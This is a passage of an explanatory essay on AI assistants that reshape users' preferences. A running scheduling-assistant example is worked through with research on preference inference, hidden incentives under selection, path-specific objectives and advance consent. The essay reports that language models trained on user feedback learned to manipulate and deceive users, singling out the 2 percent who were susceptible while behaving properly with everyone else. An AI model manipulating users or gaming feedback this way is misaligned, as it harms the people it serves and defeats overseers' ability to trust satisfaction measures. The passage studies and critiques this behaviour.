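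They also doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In one example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who will then want more conspiracy content. In another, an AI trainer can nudge a tired Diana off the sofa, and she will later be glad of the nudges. The numbers are identical in the two cases, yet most people would object to the first and many would welcome the second. Ana's ratings don't show whether she is more like Bob or Diana. Automation may have taken away something she valued, or freed her from a chore she had been clinging to.

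In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person can choose rationally even when the choice will change who they are, which some philosophers deny. The person can give weights to their past, present and future selves and maximise the weighted average of what those selves value. If Ana gives her starting self a weight of w and her later self a weight of 1 − w, asking is worth 0.4 + 0.4w and booking is worth 0.9 − 0.4w, so she should choose asking if w is above 0.625.

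This makes the disagreement precise, but Ana still has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that reassessing them at each decision can make plans inconsistent. For example, Ana might give her starting self 70 percent of the weight and plan to go back to asking after a six-month trial of automation. If by then she gives that self only 30 percent, she will drop the plan.

### Why clicks can't settle the matter

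Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that Ana's behaviour alone can't reveal what she really wants, apart from any influence on her. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

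Any behaviour can be explained by any reward function, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. If Ana always declines calls before ten, she may dislike early calls and be good at getting what she wants, or she may love them and always act against her own wishes. More observations can't show which is true, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

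When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, because the "perfectly bad" explanation is just the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly more complicated. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the user wants nothing and just happens to act as she does.

They apply the same reasoning to an agent that overrides a person's preferences. In Ana's case, three explanations fit all her clicks before and after automation:

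- She acts rationally throughout, and she really does want different things before and after.
- Automation took over her judgement, but by coincidence her new habits suit what she now wants.
- She has wanted to be asked all along, and automation pushed her into habits that don't serve her.

If the third explanation is right, every booking she now welcomes leaves her 0.3 points worse off by her own lasting standard, whereas if the first is right, she loses nothing. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes a chatbot making a similar choice between explanations. A user keeps refusing to write a report but stays in the conversation, and the chatbot takes this as a sign that he would rather finish the report first and rest afterwards.

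Weighting the two explanations by their probability isn't safe either. Suppose the assistant gives the first explanation a probability of q. Once the change is complete, booking is worth 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), which beats asking when q is above 0.75. But the assistant also influences which new preferences Ana develops. If it could give her a taste so easily satisfied that she rated bookings at 2 on the same scale, the threshold would fall to 0.2. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an agent can therefore gain by overriding people even when it thinks the new preferences are probably not really theirs.

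People judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Asking Ana what she wants also requires such an assumption, since her answer is more behaviour to interpret. The four tests assume that a choice counts for more if she makes it with attention, accurate information and practice, which most people would accept but click logs can't prove.

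### The case for one-step learners

A bandit may seem to avoid the problem. Changing Ana raises ratings only in later rounds, which a bandit ignores, so it has no incentive to change her. With her starting preferences, it compares 0.8 with 0.5 and asks, without accounting for the better ratings that would follow six bad months. Several researchers have recommended short-sighted learners for this reason.

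The argument is sound, but it shows only that a bandit has no incentive to change a user's preferences. The bandit has no incentive to preserve them either. Suppose Ana has always preferred the assistant to book her colleagues' meetings. A bandit will rightly book them, and months of this may also make her less keen to arrange client calls herself. The bandit isn't trained to cause that effect or to avoid it. When her ratings for client calls change, it will start booking those too.

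Some influence also increases reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but later leaves users disillusioned. A recommender that considers only the next step always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead learns to avoid it. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people, but it also stops the agent from accounting for the delayed harm of other kinds of influence.

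### How selection brings the incentive back

If someone selects among learners by their later results, even a learner that ignores the future can end up acting as if it were planning for it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. They tested whether a change in training could make a learner act on such an incentive.

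In Krueger and colleagues' simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a whole point to the next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should defect, and ordinary ones almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. None of them counted future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate scored better later, so the selection step copied them.

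Krueger and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated news readers, whose interest in a topic grew whenever the system showed it to them. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change. It shows that selection can increase a recommender's influence on readers without any change to the reward.

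A company can do the same to Ana without meaning to. Suppose it ships two assistants, one that asks and one that books, both one-step learners, and keeps whichever has happier users at the end of the year. By then the asking assistant's users rate it 0.8 and the booking assistant's users rate it 0.9, so the company keeps the booking assistant, which changed what its users want. Averaging the ratings over the whole year would avoid the mistake here, because the averages are 0.8 for asking and 0.7 for booking. Over three years, though, the average also favours booking.

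Training for retention has the same effect. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted long-term result, such as how long the user will stay. The company repeatedly collects data on the current version's users, retrains the predictor and releases it again. Each cycle estimates the long-run value of the current policy and then improves on it, which is a standard way to do full reinforcement learning. With accurate predictions, the recommender ends up with the policy that a far-sighted planner would choose, even though it makes only one choice at a time. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because real predictions are less accurate and real users keep changing.

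This can happen without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran a one-step version of Q-learning on the cooperation test with no selection, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its past choices determined the situations it learned from. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the round before, so cooperating seemed to go with good rewards. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake if it ignored how long it had been booking. Most of its data on bookings would come from months when she was already used to them, and it would credit each booking with the 0.9.

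### When one round lasts all afternoon

The one-step argument also assumes that a round is too short for the agent to change the user and benefit from the change. That was reasonable for LookOut, which made one choice about one email. A modern agent might spend an afternoon reorganising Ana's calendar for the month, exchange thirty messages with her, and receive a single rating at the end.

If training treats the afternoon as one round, the agent can spend the first hour persuading Ana that she is better off not arranging her own meetings, and she rates it after she has been persuaded. This is the final-preferences standard, which Carroll and colleagues consider even more permissive of influence than the current-preferences one. They note that standard training on human feedback counts as one-step if a step is a whole reply, but resembles the final-preferences standard if a step is a single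 word or word fragment. The algorithm is the same under either description, so the definition of a step matters less than how much the agent can influence the user before she rates it.

### Evidence from models trained on feedback

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In a company with 1,000 users, that would be 20 people, too few to change an average satisfaction score much.

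Evidence from real users in 2025 and 2026 is less direct. The flattering GPT-4o update and the study of Claude users' ratings suggest that people sometimes reward an AI for behavior that doesn't serve them, but neither shows whether training on feedback changed what users wanted. Experiments with simulated users can't show this either, because the researcher decides how easily the simulated users give in.

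Finding out would require measuring the same people repeatedly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that asks people to judge an AI's answer when they get it and again at later decision points, once they have seen some of the consequences. Eight people tried it for two weeks. Two weeks is far too short to detect the kind of change in Ana's case, but a longer study could use the same method.

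### Leaving out gains made by changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a remedy that doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are best. The designer marks some part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

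In Ana's case, the delicate part is how she feels about arranging meetings. To value three years of booking, the assistant first estimates how her feelings would have developed under a default, such as asking. It then scores the bookings by those feelings, which gives 36 × 0.5 = 18 points instead of 30. This leaves out the 12 points that came from changing her feelings. Asking scores 28.8, so the assistant asks.

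The assistant can still adapt if Ana's wishes change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot hurrying to an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round and earns 1. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Likewise, if Ana's new job makes her glad to delegate, the assistant can book more.

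The method removes the incentive to change Ana's preferences, but it doesn't prevent changes as side effects. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add a third condition, that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In their version of the news simulation, path-specific training slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. If Ana loses her taste for scheduling because she no longer does any, her preferences aren't stable in this sense, and the method won't protect them.

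It is also hard to apply. Except for effects over a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity the agent should maximise, because nobody can observe the same Ana both with and without automation. Designers therefore need a simulation or strong assumptions about how she would have developed. They must also decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. And an assistant that leaves out every gain made by changing the user gets no credit for teaching her something useful, which seems acceptable for a scheduling assistant but not for a tutor.

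### Asking in advance

Ana could make part of that decision herself. When she installs the assistant, it might ask whether she would mind losing interest in arranging her own meetings. Her ratings don't contain the answer, because she may give bookings 0.5 today whether she hopes to stop caring about her calendar or dreads the change. Carroll and colleagues call such attitudes meta-preferences and suggest letting people's reward functions score changes in their own preferences.

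Asking users whether they approve of a change only after it has happened isn't enough. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement after it. By that test, automating Ana's calendar was legitimate, since she now prefers it by 0.9 to 0.4. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have produced the approval, and proposes that the person should judge it beneficial both before and after. The automation fails this test because Ana's initial preferences don't favour it. Carroll and colleagues' last standard extends this idea to long sequences of actions.

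The objection to advance consent is that it gives the earlier self power over the later one. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Holding her to the first request may protect her from a moment's weakness, or it may be disrespectful. People are also bad at predicting their future feelings, so Ana may agree to a change she can't yet imagine.

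Her advance answer is probably more useful for deciding when the assistant should check with her than for limiting what she can want later. She might say, "If I haven't arranged a client call myself for two months, ask me whether I'm happy with that." When the assistant asks, she can answer as she likes, and she will be making the decision knowingly.

### Going back to asking for a while

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person's awareness, from character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If Ana decides to learn to delegate and comes to enjoy it, that is character planning. If the assistant leaves her no meetings to arrange and she comes to think that arranging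 them was never much fun, her change of preference resembles the fox's.

Elster also separates adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both options and learned which she prefers will usually keep that preference when both are available again. An adaptive preference tends to reverse. This suggests a test for Ana. For two weeks a year, the assistant could go back to asking, and she could arrange some of the calls herself. If the old pleasure returns, her liking for automation was at least partly an adaptation to having no alternative.

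If she handles five relevant calls a week, the two-week break affects ten of them. By her later ratings, she loses 0.5 points on each, or 5 points out of about 225 for the year. That is a small loss for keeping the choice open. The break would also keep her in practice, so a lost skill is less likely to be mistaken for a changed preference.

The break isn't a neutral test, though. Two weeks may be too short for an old taste to return, and the first few days will mostly show that she is rusty. A longer break could create a taste for asking, just as automation created a taste for booking, and every setting of the assistant influences her to some degree. She may also find the break patronising, and should be able to cancel it if so. The assistant can tell her why it suggested the break, and it shouldn't count her refusal as evidence that she prefers automation.
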